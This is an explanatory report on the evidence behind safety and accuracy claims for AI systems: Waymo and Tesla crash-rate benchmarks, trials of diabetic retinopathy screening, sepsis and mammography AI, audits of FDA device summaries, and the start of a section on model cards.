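The 68% reduction uses a human crash rate that weights each city by the miles people drive there, so Los Angeles, where people drive a lot, counts for more than its share of Waymo's mileage. Weighting the city rates by Waymo's mileage instead changes the reduction only slightly, to about 67%.

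#### Slow roads and dark streets

Teoh and colleagues excluded human drivers' crashes and mileage on interstates and freeways, because driverless Waymo cars did not use them at the time. These roads had 22% of the human crashes in the areas studied, so the 68% figure does not cover those crashes.

Even on the remaining roads, Waymo's crashes were more concentrated where speed limits were low. Of its 64 crashes, 48% were on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, against 8% of human crashes. None were on roads with a limit above 45 mph, where human drivers had about 20% of their crashes. The police recorded no speed limit for almost a quarter of the human crashes, but leaving those out only raises the 8% to 10%.

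These are shares of crashes, not crash rates. They could mean that Waymo's cars drive mostly on slow streets, that they are especially good at avoiding crashes on faster ones, or both. The researchers could not separate these explanations because they did not have the mileage at each speed limit for Waymo and for human drivers. Part of Waymo's advantage may therefore come from easier roads. The comparison may also be unfair to Waymo, since slow city streets can have many crashes per mile, although those crashes tend to be less severe.

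Waymo's conditions may have been harder in one respect, since 41% of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human crashes. Only two of Waymo's crashes were on wet roads, which is too few to draw conclusions about rain.

#### Empty cars

A robotaxi often drives empty, on the way to a passenger or back to a depot, while a human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could be hurt. In the IIHS data, 31 of the 64 crashed Waymo cars (48%) were empty. Of the empty cars' crashes, 19% involved a known or possible injury, compared with 45% of the occupied cars' crashes.

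If crashes involving Waymo's empty cars had led to injuries as often as those involving its occupied cars, Waymo would have had about 29 crashes with a known or possible injury instead of 21, and its rate of such crashes would have been about 66% below the human rate instead of 75%. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found a larger effect on a different measure, the share of crashes that cause an injury. In crashes severe enough to cause a clear injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. The share was 44% for occupied driverless cars, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven cars.

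Whether to adjust for empty robotaxis depends on what the reader wants to know. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and driving is not protected by other robotaxis being empty. For a city counting its injuries, a crash is less harmful when one of the cars is empty, though Teoh and colleagues point out that this benefit could shrink or reverse if empty robotaxis add enough traffic. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen about as much as injury crashes. This is fairly strong evidence that empty cars do not explain most of the difference.

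### Two human injury rates for San Francisco

The injury crash rate for human drivers in San Francisco is 1.27 per million miles in the IIHS study and 7.25 in Waymo's March 2026 table, almost six times as high. The figures differ because they cover different roads and count different crashes.

One difference is that only Waymo corrects for unreported crashes. The same correction would raise the IIHS rates by 47%, to 1.96 per million miles in Phoenix, against Waymo's 2.03, and to 2.54 in Los Angeles, against Waymo's 2.42. The correction alone therefore accounts for almost the whole gap in those two cities. In San Francisco, it would raise the IIHS rate only to 1.87, leaving a nearly fourfold gap.

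Geography probably explains most of the rest of the gap. The IIHS researchers used the Census Bureau's urbanized area, which includes Oakland and many suburbs. Waymo uses county data, and San Francisco County is small, dense, and contains only the city. Waymo then weights the rate toward the neighborhoods where its cars spend the most time. If that adjustment were 29% in San Francisco, as it was on average in 2024, a roughly threefold gap would remain.

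Smaller differences may also contribute. Waymo's benchmark covers only passenger vehicles, while the IIHS one covers all vehicles. California's crash records often lacked coordinates, so the IIHS researchers had to match many crashes to the area by place name and could have missed some.

A city rate is the better benchmark for a service that drives mostly in the city, so the IIHS figure of 35% fewer crashes probably understates Waymo's advantage in San Francisco. A benchmark of 7.25 would be far too high for a service covering the whole Bay Area. The gap also shows that a label such as "human drivers in San Francisco" is too vague to define a benchmark.

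Dividing Waymo's crash rate from one study by the human rate from the other would be a mistake, because the studies also count Waymo's crashes differently. The IIHS researchers excluded 31 of the 56 minor-injury crashes in their sample, which included several companies' cars, because they judged that a reasonable person would not have reported them. Within each study, Waymo's injury-crash rate in San Francisco was lower than the human rate, by 76% in the IIHS study and 90% in Waymo's March table. Over all cities, the reductions were 81% and 82%. The two teams handled the reporting problem in opposite ways and reached nearly the same overall result, which makes it less likely that either method alone produced Waymo's advantage.

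### Waymo's case for matching

Waymo argues that the only fair method is to match the human benchmark to the miles its cars drive. Its evidence for this is good, although it might look suspicious that the company calculates the benchmark itself and that its adjustments raise the human crash rate. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) summarizes two of the company's studies. In the first, researchers compared fatal crashes in the 50 most populous American urban areas and found that, on surface streets, drivers in Memphis had 8.4 times the fatal crash rate of drivers in Boston. Using a national average would therefore overstate a robotaxi's relative safety about threefold in Boston and understate it about threefold in Memphis.

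The 2.3-to-1 ratio between surface streets and freeways comes from the same study. A benchmark that combined both road types would therefore be too low for a fleet that stays on city streets. Waymo says the ratio agrees with its earlier research on freeway benchmarks.

The second study also accounts for time of day, using crash records and hourly traffic counts for Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Between midnight and 4 a.m., human crash rates were 2 to 5 times the average on weekdays and 2.5 to 6 times on weekends. People drive only 1.5% of their miles in those hours, so those hours have little effect on an ordinary benchmark, but Waymo drives about four times that share of its miles overnight.

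As a rough estimate, if the human crash rate in those hours is four times the average and Waymo drives 6% of its miles then, a benchmark matched by time would be about 14% higher than the usual one. Waymo's main comparison makes no such adjustment because its traffic data are annual averages, so on this point it probably makes Waymo look less safe relative to human drivers than it is.

The time-matched study found that, over 127 million miles, Waymo had 359 fewer injury crashes than people driving at the same places and times would have had, or 2.8 fewer per million miles. Of the avoided crashes, 53% would have happened between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. Waymo's ordinary comparison for the same four areas, in the release covering data through December 2025, gives 3.2 avoided crashes per million miles. Matching by time should have made the number larger, so the two benchmarks must differ in other ways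 too, and the time-matched result doesn't justify raising the 82% figure to account for night driving.

Matching makes a comparison fairer, but it also ties the result to where and when Waymo's customers rode. Teoh and colleagues say that their result may not apply to Waymo's future locations or to other companies.

Both studies compare Waymo with all human drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and those in old cars. That is the right comparison for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary driving, but it is more favorable to Waymo than a comparison with sober, attentive drivers. Waymo says that a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers is hard to calculate because nobody knows how many miles people drive while impaired or distracted.

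A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury insurance claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The age of the human-driven cars therefore explains very little of the difference.

### When the driver chooses the conditions

Crash-rate claims are harder to interpret for driver-assistance systems. A driverless taxi has to complete every trip it accepts. A driver-assistance system operates only when a person switches it on, usually on roads where it works well, and the person is supposed to supervise it throughout. Its crash rate therefore reflects how the person and the system perform together on the parts of trips where the person chose to use it.

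Road type alone can make a system look much safer than it is. Suppose a system has no effect on safety, and drivers use it for trips that are 90% on freeways, while their other driving is 40% on freeways. If the crash rate on surface streets is 2.3 times the rate on freeways, the ratio for fatal crashes in Waymo's study, the assisted miles will have 37% fewer crashes per mile than the unassisted miles.

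In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (2023), transportation researcher Noah Goodall examined crash rates for Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. A claimed 43% advantage in crash rate fell to 10% after Goodall controlled for freeway driving, so about three-quarters of the apparent benefit came from where people used the system.

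Tesla's safety reports have made a similar comparison. For the third quarter of 2025, the company reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot technology in use, and one per 993,000 miles in Teslas driven without it. These rates imply 84% fewer crashes per mile with Autopilot, which is close to Waymo's figure for injury crashes, but the two percentages measure different things. Tesla's quarterly figures count crashes in which an airbag or another active restraint deployed, and they do not separate freeways from city streets or adjust for weather, time of day or who was driving. Goodall's correction can't simply be applied to them, because the software and the ways people use it have changed.

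A count of crashes with the system engaged could miss those in which the system runs into difficulty and the driver takes over just before impact. Tesla includes crashes in which the system switched off within five seconds of impact. The IIHS researchers treated a robotaxi as driving itself if a human supervisor took over only to avoid an imminent crash. These rules cover late takeovers, but not cases in which an attentive driver took over earlier and prevented a crash. Those cases count as safe miles for the assisted car, although the system alone might have crashed.

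A better study would compare the same drivers on the same roads with and without the system available, ideally with availability assigned at random. Without such a study, researchers can at least compare assisted and unassisted miles on similar roads, at similar times, in cars of similar age. That comparison would still reflect any tendency of drivers to switch the system on only when they feel comfortable doing so.

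### How much error the comparisons can absorb

All these studies are observational. None randomly assigned trips to robotaxis and human drivers, so an unmeasured difference between the trips could account for part of any result. Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes is 5.6 times its own crash rate, so if its crash counts and mileage are right, the benchmark would have to be 5.6 times too high for Waymo to have no advantage. The known adjustments are far smaller, and removing the two largest still leaves a 66% reduction. A claimed advantage of 10% or 20% would leave much less room for error.

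A benchmark that was merely too high would exaggerate Waymo's advantage in every type of crash, but the reported advantage varies widely by type. Waymo reports 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against 404 expected, a reduction of 96%, and 88 front-to-rear crashes, against 169 expected, a reduction of 48%. If the benchmarks were cut in half, the intersection reduction would still be 93%, but Waymo would have slightly more front-to-rear crashes than expected of human drivers. The evidence that its cars avoid intersection crashes is therefore very strong, and it depends much less on the benchmark than the evidence on front-to-rear crashes does.

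Front-to-rear crashes also include those in which another driver hits the Waymo. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate of running into the vehicle ahead was 91% below the human rate, based on two crashes. Its rate of being hit from behind was 40% lower, but the difference was not statistically clear. Other people's driving limits how much a robotaxi can reduce such crashes.

Jang tested the pattern without mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types, using a language model to classify company reports from 2021 to 2024. Single-vehicle crashes' share of driverless crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times their share of human crashes, depending on how minor crashes were filtered. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, the range was 0.23 to 0.46, although that result depends more on the model's classifications. The method can include every company that files crash reports, even those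 that keep their mileage secret. But it can't show whether a company's cars crash more or less often than human drivers, because a fleet that had ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

There is still little evidence on deaths. IIHS researchers found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles, but human drivers in the same areas would be expected to have only about 1.1 over that distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of having none. Waymo says that even its current mileage is too small for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes, so it reports deaths together with serious injuries.

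A pooled rate is also a poor measure of how safe the latest software is. The 271.3 million miles include every version that Waymo has run without a driver. The company pools them because splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each part. In Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, its injury crash rate was 0.71 per million miles up to December 2025. Subtracting the totals in that release from those in the June one gives a rate of about 0.58 for the first half of 2026. The rate fell in all four cities, so a shift in driving between them doesn't explain the drop. Better software, easier streets or more freeway driving could each explain it, and the published totals aren't detailed enough to show which did.

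Crash rates cannot be compared for most other companies. The IIHS researchers also had crash reports for Cruise and Zoox, but compared only Waymo with human drivers because the others published little or no mileage. Cruise had 41 police-reportable crashes without a human driver and Waymo had 64, but without the miles driven, these counts do not show which company's cars were safer.

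## Trials and field validations of medical AI

Unlike crash comparisons, a clinical trial begins with a list of participants, so readers can count how many of them the final accuracy figure includes and ask what happened to the rest.

Trials of diagnostic tests usually report two measures of accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. If 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease and the test flags 90 of those 100, its sensitivity is 90%. If it clears 810 of the other 900, its specificity is also 90%. People whom the researchers leave out of the analysis don't count toward either measure.

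Take a woman with diabetes who arrives at a clinic where an AI system screens for diabetic retinopathy. She can drop out of the count in four ways:

- the trial's eligibility rules turn her away, perhaps because her vision is already blurred;
- the device's indications do not cover her, perhaps because a doctor has already diagnosed retinopathy;
- the software rejects her photographs as too poor to read;
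- the experts who supply the reference diagnosis, the best available answer about whether she has the disease, cannot grade her images.

Eligibility rules and indications exclude some people before enrollment, so a trial report usually has no accuracy figure for them. Rejected photographs and missing diagnoses arise after enrollment, and a careful report counts them.

### The IDx-DR trial

The trial behind the FDA's 2018 authorization of IDx-DR is a good example because its report accounts for almost every participant. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the enrollment of 900 people at ten American primary care clinics. The system's maker paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and kept the results from the company until the end.

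Participants were at least 22 years old and had diabetes but no diagnosis of retinopathy. The trial excluded people with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, people who had received laser treatment or injections in the eye, and anyone an investigator considered unsuitable.

Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. If the software rejected three attempts, they widened the patient's pupils with drops and tried up to three more times. A certified photographer then took wider, stereoscopic images with a different camera, and three expert readers in Wisconsin graded them to give the reference diagnosis.

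| Stage | People remaining |
|---|---|
| Enrolled | 900 |
| Completed all procedures | 892 |
| Had a reference diagnosis | 852 |
| Also had a result from the software | 819 |

Of the 819 participants, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and IDx-DR flagged 173 of them, a sensitivity of 87.4%. It gave a negative result for 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 89.5%. The published headline figures of 87.2% and 90.7% come from a statistical model.

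#### Counting the unread patients

The software could not read the images of 33 people who had a reference diagnosis. Ten of them had the disease, and the sensitivity of 87.4% excludes them. How much this matters depends on what a clinic does with patients who get no result. The table shows both measures recalculated for two possible policies.

| Patients with unreadable images | Sensitivity | Specificity |
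|---|---|---|
| Left out, as published | 87.4% (173 of 198) | 89.5% (556 of 621) |
| Sent home as if healthy | 83.2% (173 of 208) | 89.9% (579 of 644) |
| Referred to an eye specialist | 88.0% (183 of 208) | 86.3% (556 of 644) |

The device's label requires clinics to refer patients who get no result. The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* page reproduces, warns that a patient who gets no result even after eye drops may have retinopathy that threatens their sight. If a clinic follows the label and patients keep their appointments, the published sensitivity is about right, but 23 referrals are unnecessary. If nobody follows up with these patients, the screening program misses one in six people with the disease instead of one in eight.

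The 83.2% sensitivity is below the 85% performance goal that the company and the FDA had set, but the formal statistical test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75%. The trial would still have passed with the unread patients counted as missed, because the lower end of the 95% confidence interval would be about 77%.

Another 40 people had no reference diagnosis. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated a worst case in which the software was wrong about every one of them, which gave a sensitivity of 80.7%. They did not combine this with the unread patients. Doing so lowers the sensitivity to about 77%, with a confidence interval that extends to about 71%, and the trial would then have failed its test. This is an extreme assumption, since the software would hardly be wrong 40 times in a row, but it shows how much uncertainty a loss of 8% of patients can create. (One passage of the FDA's summary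 gives 35 people without a reference diagnosis and 38 with unreadable images, instead of 40 and 33. Ten of the unread patients have the disease in both versions.)

Of the 73 participants left out of the analysis because they lacked a full result, 48% had a cloudy lens or one that the readers could not assess, compared with 10% of those analyzed. They were also more often 65 or older (48% against 31%) and more often Black (47% against 28%). Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race. Comparing Black participants with everyone else does give a gap that chance alone would rarely produce, but a comparison chosen after seeing the table calls for caution.

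#### Spectrum bias

A test's accuracy depends on the mix of easy and hard cases, an effect medical researchers call spectrum bias. Advanced disease is usually easier to detect than early disease, so sensitivity will be higher in a trial with many advanced cases.

The IDx-DR trial shows on a small scale how sensitivity depends on the share of patients with severe disease. Of the 198 people with the disease, 38 (19%) had a form that threatened their sight. The software flagged 37 of those 38 (97%) and 136 of the other 160 (85%), for an overall sensitivity of 87.4%. At the same rates, overall sensitivity would be about 91% if half of the diseased patients had the sight-threatening form, and 85% if none did.

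Partway through the trial, recruiters began to look for people with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough disease. These recruits made up 319 of the 819 people analyzed and 101 of the 198 with the disease. The researchers corrected specificity, but not sensitivity, for this recruitment. Sensitivity could therefore be somewhat lower in an ordinary clinic than in the trial, though the 85% sensitivity for milder cases suggests that the effect is small.

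The software had a sensitivity of 87% in the trial, while an almost identical version had reached 97% on a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to the trial's stricter reference diagnosis, to images taken by novices, and to a less selected group of patients. The trial result still compares well with human performance, since eye specialists who examined patients directly found between 33% and 73% of cases in earlier studies with the same grading scale.

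### Eye screening since 2018

Reported sensitivities have mostly been higher for later systems. According to Innolitics, the American company AEYE Health tested its AEYE-DS system on 531 people before the system was cleared in 2022. Sensitivity was 94.7% with two images per eye, but the confidence interval extends down to about 85%, so the true figure could be close to that of IDx-DR. In August 2026, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, several of whom work for AEYE Health, reported on three trials of AEYE-DS with more than 1,200 patients in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*.

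A much larger evaluation, in England's national eye screening program, covered 30,405 consecutive screening episodes. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that the EyeArt system detected 95.7% of the retinopathy that needed referral. Consecutive patients are valuable evidence because they were not selected for being easy to photograph. But the disease threshold and reference diagnosis differed from those in the American trials, so the percentages cannot be used to rank the systems.

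The company tested a later version of IDx-DR by running it on the stored images from the 2018 trial. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* lists 850 people with usable results, 31 more than in the original analysis, and a sensitivity of 87.7%. Reusing the images allows a direct comparison between versions but adds no evidence about new patients or clinics.

The company's successor system works with a cheaper handheld camera that covers less of the retina and takes one image per eye. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes how the company tested the new system on new patients at eight primary care sites in 2023, because results with the old tabletop camera could not show how it would perform.

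### Google's system in Thai clinics

In Thailand, image quality became a problem as soon as Google's AI system for reading eye photographs was used outside a research setting. The country had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retina specialists, and its health ministry wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to an eye doctor. The AI system was meant to give a result during the visit.

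Google already had evidence of the system's accuracy on Thai patients. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared it with human graders on 25,326 images from the national screening program. All the images were gradable, so the study did not measure how often the system would be unable to give an answer.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, then observed the system in use and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics. They were studying how the system fitted into daily work, so they did not measure its sensitivity. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images. Most clinics had no room that staff could darken, and photographs taken in a bright room are dimmer because pupils stay small. Slow internet connections also delayed results.

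Patients whose images the system rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day. For someone without a car or paid leave, that could be worse than the old arrangement, in which a doctor might have made do with the same photograph. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected an image they thought was readable.

The 21% from Thailand is not directly comparable with the 4% of patients in the American trial whose images IDx-DR could not read. The Thai figure is a share of images, and one patient can have several, while the American figure is a share of patients after as many as six attempts, with eye drops for those who needed them. A clinic without time for six attempts should expect more rejections than the American trial had.

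Strict rejection rules make medical sense because a confident wrong answer from a blurred photograph could lead to a patient losing their sight. Looser rules would have given more patients an answer, but with more errors.

Google later took part in a prospective study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, which handled these patients differently by making an ungradable image a reason for referral, along with disease and poor eyesight. Between December 2018 and March 2020, the researchers screened 7,940 people and analyzed 7,651, of whom 2,412 (31.5%) received a referral. The system's accuracy for sight-threatening retinopathy was 94.7%. Retina specialists also checked every image as a precaution, so the study is good evidence about the system's readings but weaker evidence about what would happen without that check.

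### Epic's sepsis model

An eye screening happens once, but a hospital warning system produces a new score every few minutes, so its measured accuracy depends on which patients and which hours the evaluators count. Epic Systems, whose records software covers about half of American patients, sells a model that estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals were using it by 2021.

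That year, a University of Michigan team led by Andrew Wong published a test of the model on 27,697 patients across 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. The team measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported that the model's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents.

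At the alert threshold the hospital used, sensitivity was 33% and specificity 83%. The system detected sepsis in about 840 patients, missed it in about 1,710, and raised false alarms for about 6,100.

Epic replied that the researchers had not done the tuning that should precede use, and that they had used a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but also lower the sensitivity below 33%. The choice of threshold can't explain the gap between the AUC of 0.63 and Epic's figures, because the AUC doesn't depend on any threshold. According to MedCity News (2021), Epic also pointed to a study at the University of Colorado's hospitals in which its model was more accurate than their existing warning score, which could be true even if both were poor.

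Epic and the Michigan team probably reached different results because they were counting different things. Epic defined sepsis by billing codes and its onset by when a clinician intervened. A member of the Michigan team said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

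The timing of the scores used in an evaluation matters because the first version of the sepsis model used antibiotic orders as an input. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the patient's score goes up. Evaluators who count scores from after that point credit the model with the doctor's suspicion. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study in which the model could not separate high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that the model's AUC has ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in published tests conducted outside its developer.

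Some of that range is due to spectrum bias. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarizes a comparison of nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where patients had more sepsis, other illnesses and cancer. The sickest patients resemble one another in many ways whether or not they have sepsis, so it is harder to tell which of them have it.

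#### The revised model and its missing first hour

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which uses a different statistical method and lets each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. It beat the old version at every site, including when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

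Those results leave out some sepsis cases. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient's blood count is not back, because those scores are erratic. The researchers therefore dropped every patient who developed sepsis within the first hour without a blood count. They then set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of the remaining cases. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, counts the dropped cases as missed.

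| Health system | AUC | Sepsis cases dropped | Sensitivity, remaining cases | Sensitivity, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 30.1% | 60% | 42% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 15.4% | 60% | 51% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 9.8% | 60% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 20.0% | 60% | 48% |

The exclusion is medically reasonable. A warning based on erratic scores would waste time, and emergency department staff are already closely watching patients who arrived within the last hour. Counting those patients as missed may therefore overstate the harm. But a hospital that expects warnings for 60% of its sepsis cases could get them for 42%, and the difference depends partly on how quickly its laboratory returns blood counts.

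The count also leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody recognized or treated, because the researchers identified sepsis in the records by requiring a culture of blood or another body fluid and at least two doses of antibiotics. These patients would have benefited most from a warning. Ungradable reference images leave the same gap in eye screening, but the missed sepsis patients cannot be counted.

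An alert threshold that works at one hospital may not work at another. The sepsis model's threshold for catching 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. Between 74% and 87% of the patients flagged at these thresholds did not have sepsis. All four health systems had first adjusted the model to their own patients, so the results don't show how it performs without that adjustment. In August 2025, 95 health care organizations used the new version of the model, and more than 100 still used the old one.

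### The Swedish mammography trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the full results of the strongest trial of medical AI so far, a Swedish trial of breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. The analysis left out only 19 of them, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026).

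In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the AI group, one radiologist read the mammograms that the AI system sorted as lower-risk, and two read the rest. The system also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the comparison group. Because a radiologist read every image, a woman still got an answer if the AI system handled her mammogram badly.

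| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity in extremely dense breasts | 71.1% | 60% |

The figures for dense breasts come from Diagnostic Imaging (2026). Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last one. Doctors can't biopsy 100,000 healthy women to find out what screening missed, so the researchers waited to see which interval cancers appeared.

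The trial met its main aim of showing that AI-supported screening left no more interval cancers than the standard method. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference could be due to chance.

Sensitivity rose mostly because screening with AI found more cancers, and only slightly because fewer appeared afterwards. The published rates imply that screening with AI detected about 338 cancers and was followed by 82 interval cancers, while standard screening detected 262 and was followed by 93. Random assignment should have put nearly the same number of cancers in each group, yet the totals were about 420 with AI and 355 without. Some of the additional 65 were probably cancers that the next screening round would have caught, and some might never have caused harm.

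The trial's low dropout rate makes its results reliable for the women who took part, but does not show that they hold in other settings. Gommers and colleagues name several limits on how widely the results apply: they tested one AI system with one make of mammography machine in a single country, and their radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. Less experienced radiologists might gain more from AI, or might accept its mistakes more often. The trial included only women who came for screening, so its percentages describe cancers in that group.

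### What the FDA's public summaries disclose

Few AI devices have evidence of this quality, and for most, outsiders can't find out on whom the maker tested them. The FDA had listed 1,614 authorizations of AI-enabled devices by June 2026, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. About 96% took a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Showing equivalence does not always require a new clinical study.

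The FDA publishes a summary of each decision. For *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) read the summaries of all 691 AI devices that the agency had cleared by July 2023 and recorded what each one disclosed.

| Information in the summary | Devices, out of 691 |
|---|---|
| Study design | 368 (53%) |
| Number of people or cases tested | 323 (47%) |
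| Number of test sites | 127 (18%) |
| Separate results for any subgroup | 60 (9%) |
| Demographic makeup of the test population | 31 (4.5%) |

In the summaries that gave these numbers, the typical test had 300 participants and four sites. Subgroup results were most often reported by sex (49 devices), followed by age (37) and race or ethnicity (17).

Disclosure has improved from a low starting point. Lin and colleagues found subgroup results for 19% of the devices cleared since 2021, compared with 2.5% of earlier ones. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 73 of 168 summaries for devices authorized in 2024 included data on participants' sex, and 26 included data on race or ethnicity.

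Other audits used different definitions and reached similar conclusions. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined 903 devices listed as of August 2024. The documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices, stated that there had been none for 218, and did not specify either way for 180. Of the 505 studies, 145 had information on sex subgroups and 117 on age subgroups.

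Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found registered trials for 34 devices, only nine of which had any subgroup analysis. Almost all the trials excluded children, and many excluded people who did not speak English. They report that five of twelve cardiovascular trials (42%) and one of three radiology trials (33%) excluded pregnant women, but these samples are very small.

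These counts do not prove that makers did not test their devices on varied patients. Companies send the FDA more than it publishes, and Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that the agency does monitoring that outsiders cannot see. A hospital choosing a product has only what the FDA publishes and whatever the seller will share.

*The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* covers 545 validation studies of radiology products. In 392 of them, the researchers gave the number of patients by age, sex or race, but they also gave the results for each group in only 77. A buyer can therefore often learn that a study included older women, for instance, without learning how well the product worked for them.

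The make of scanner is another condition that documents often omit. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, which covers Japanese approvals, found results by scanner manufacturer for only three products (15%). One of them, a lung nodule detector, had a sensitivity of 65% on GE machines and 69% on Canon ones, and its false alarms ranged from 1.3 to 2.0 per patient across manufacturers. The difference in sensitivity is modest, but a radiologist would notice about 50% more false alarms.

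### When a sound exclusion misleads a buyer

Most of the exclusions in these trials make clinical sense. A person with blurred vision needs an eye specialist whatever a screening test finds, and someone with known retinopathy needs treatment and monitoring rather than screening. The exclusions are not an attempt to improve the results, and the IDx-DR trial set its eligibility rules before it began.

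A buyer can go wrong by applying a trial's figures to a different group of patients. In the IDx-DR trial, 92% of participants got a full result, but the rate was 71% among people with a cloudy or unassessable lens and 95% among everyone else. If the same rates held in a clinic with mostly older patients, half of whom had cataracts or other clouding of the lens, about 83% would get a full result. This estimate is rough because some of the missing results in the trial were failures of the reference images, not the software. But the clinic should plan for roughly twice the trial's share of patients without a full result, with enough specialist appointments to see them.

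A positive result would also be less reliable where the disease is rarer. In the trial, 24% of the people analyzed had the disease, as did 73% of those flagged. In a clinic where 10% of patients have it, the same sensitivity and specificity would mean that 48% of those flagged had it, so about half of the referrals would be unnecessary.

When a device's label excludes people with known retinopathy, clinics with different screening histories should not expect the same sensitivity, even if they all follow the label exactly. A clinic that has never offered eye examinations will have many patients with undiagnosed advanced disease, who all fall within the device's indications. A clinic with good annual screening will already have sent such patients to specialists, so its remaining undiagnosed cases are at an earlier stage, which the software is more likely to miss.

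Buyers can find out much of this before relying on a system. Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to test the sepsis model on their own patients, and a clinic can test eye-screening software the same way. It could photograph a few hundred consecutive patients, count how many the software rejects, and have a specialist examine everyone, including those with no result. This would give a fairly good estimate of the rejection rate but only a rough estimate of sensitivity, because if 10% of 300 patients had the disease, the sensitivity estimate would rest on only about 30 people.

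## Audits and close readings of AI model cards

Outsiders learn about a language model's limits mostly from its developer's model card or system card. A system card is a longer document that developed from the model card and reports a model's tests, limits and safeguards. The FDA publishes decision summaries for medical devices, but no regulator does so for new language models.

### The original model card and how developers fill it in

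Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, presented the model card at a conference in January 2019. Their template has nine sections, including one on intended use that also covers out-of-scope uses. One of their out-of-scope examples rules out texts shorter than 100 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), a limit any user could check. In their sample card for a program that detects smiles in photographs, they warn against using it to judge emotion, because people smile for other reasons.

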